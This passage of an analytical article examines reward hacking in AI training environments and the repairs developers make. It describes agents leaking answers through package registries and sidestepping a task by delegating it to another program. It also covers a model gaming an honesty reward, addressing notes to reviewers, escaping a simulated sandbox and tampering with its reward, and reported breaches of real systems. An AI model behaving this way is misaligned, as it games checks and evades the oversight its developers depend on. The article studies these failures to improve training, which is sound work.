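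Beigi and colleagues saw the same shift in their small experiment, where a model moved to the one weakness they had left open. In the larger run, the developers next added network rules that allow or deny particular sites and paths. They couldn't disconnect every environment because many tasks require downloading software packages. Package registries can also leak the answer, since one of them serves later versions of the repository the agent is working on. The paper gives no corresponding OpenSWE scores from after the network rules were added.

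In one task, agents had to write a database server in Rust, but one delegated the work by submitting a Rust program that only started a Python server. A runtime restriction should have prevented this, but it had silently failed to start. The developers now inspect the source code and build process before running anything.

Some leaks come from the model itself. In a cricket-betting environment based on past matches, bets won 61.8 percent of the time, compared with the 57.5 percent expected if the market were well calibrated. Zarov and colleagues think the model may have remembered results from its original training data. In a storm-insurance simulator, they altered the historical storms so that a model could not recognise the year.

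#### Repairs that hurt honest work

Stricter checks sometimes blocked legitimate programs. Zarov and colleagues had to correct false positives or hidden results in 23 repositories, and their own hardening had caused some of these problems.

They also treat crashes as a problem with the reward. Discarding a crashed session loses some data, but giving it a score of zero trains the model as if it had really failed. For example, if ambitious programs run out of memory more often than simple ones, the zeros would teach the model to write simple programs, even though nobody intended to penalise ambition.

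None of this shows how much the 305 repairs improved the model. The model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 percent before reinforcement learning to 51.8 percent at step 200, but a run without the repairs might have improved as well. The developers also changed the sandbox software and the tools that connected the agents, and they increased the time limit as training went on.

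### Checking for unfair tests as well

The company Reflection built similar safeguards into the training of its open-weight model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several, including separate grading, cleaned repositories, and judges that look for both exploited tests and unfair ones. The first two closely match Zarov and colleagues' rules of keeping reference answers outside the agent's workspace and removing later work from a repository's history.

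It is important to look for unfair tests because a test that rejects correct solutions, like a task that is too hard, can leave an exploit as the only successful attempt in its group. A search for suspiciously high scores would find only the exploit, and blocking the exploit would not fix the test.

Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. At that scale, an exploit that appears in one rollout in 10,000 would appear about 10,000 times, so occasional manual checks cannot replace automated ones.

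### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Fixing a training environment doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a case where the company returned to an earlier version of the model.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing two habits. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic traces this to other environments where the prompt did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats, much as the rubric-trained models in earlier experiments kept adding content. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits and changed the environments to keep the model from learning them again.

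Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is the more thorough remedy. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained on repaired tests quickly resumed its exploits when the flawed tests returned, and a checkpoint from before the exploits took hold would presumably have taken longer to learn them. But Anthropic changed both the starting point and the environments, and its post gives no rates for either habit before or after the changes, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

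In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its developers had been creating environments faster than its reviewers could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before it could return.

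Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Zarov and colleagues had the opposite problem with some of their checks, which blocked honest work. More sensitive checks will probably produce more false alarms, and reviewers may then become quicker to dismiss correct warnings.

#### Training on the flawed environments

Anthropic also ran the opposite experiment, deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not do so to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's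 public models.

This experiment is better evidence than the rollback because Anthropic made a known change to a known starting model. It supports the company's view that exploitable environments can cause wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish how much the spring repairs helped. All 80 environments in the experiment were flawed, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10 percent of its production environments during the freeze. The post also doesn't describe training a second copy of the model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, so some of the effect could come from intensive training on a narrow set of tasks.

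Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented more serious incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones that did occur, including three cases, which it reported in July, of models breaking into real computer systems. Both suggestions are plausible, but they would fit almost any outcome, because a summer without incidents could be credited to the repairs and any incidents could be attributed to the flaws that remained.

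### Separating a repair from everything around it

Repairing a training environment changes both how the score is calculated and what the model learns, so comparing scores from before and after the repair can be misleading. Suppose 30 percent of a model's programs are correct and another 40 percent exploit the tests. A developer then repairs the tests and trains the model for another week.

| Programs | Old tests | Repaired tests |
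|---|---|---|
| Written before the repair | 70% | 30% |
| Written a week after the repair | Not run | 45% |

Grading the old programs with the repaired tests shows that the model improved by 15 points, even though its training score fell from 70 to 45 percent. This comparison takes little work if the developer has saved the old programs. It doesn't work for changes to the agent's surroundings, such as blocking a website, because the agent might have done something else if the download had failed.

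Even the 15 points can't be credited to the repair, because another week of training on the old tests might also have produced more correct programs. To find out, the developer would have to train a second copy of the model on the old tests for a week and grade its programs with the repaired tests. That is affordable for a small research model but expensive for a leading one, and few companies would want to keep training a model on a flaw they had already found. Neither General Reasoning nor Anthropic reports such a comparison for its repairs.

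Large runs also bundle many repairs. Thaman could test four changes to an environment one at a time, but nobody could do that for 305 fixes made during a run. Repairs can depend on each other too. Removing the solution from a repository's history or blocking the network may appear useless alone, because the other route to the solution is still open, but doing both could stop the exploit.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic disclosed the February rollback six months later, in a post prompted by the July incidents, and there is no public record of how many other companies have made similar rollbacks without disclosing them. Counts of repairs are hard to interpret because they include only the flaws that somebody found. A company that reports 305 repairs may have worse environments than one that reports 30, or it may have looked harder.
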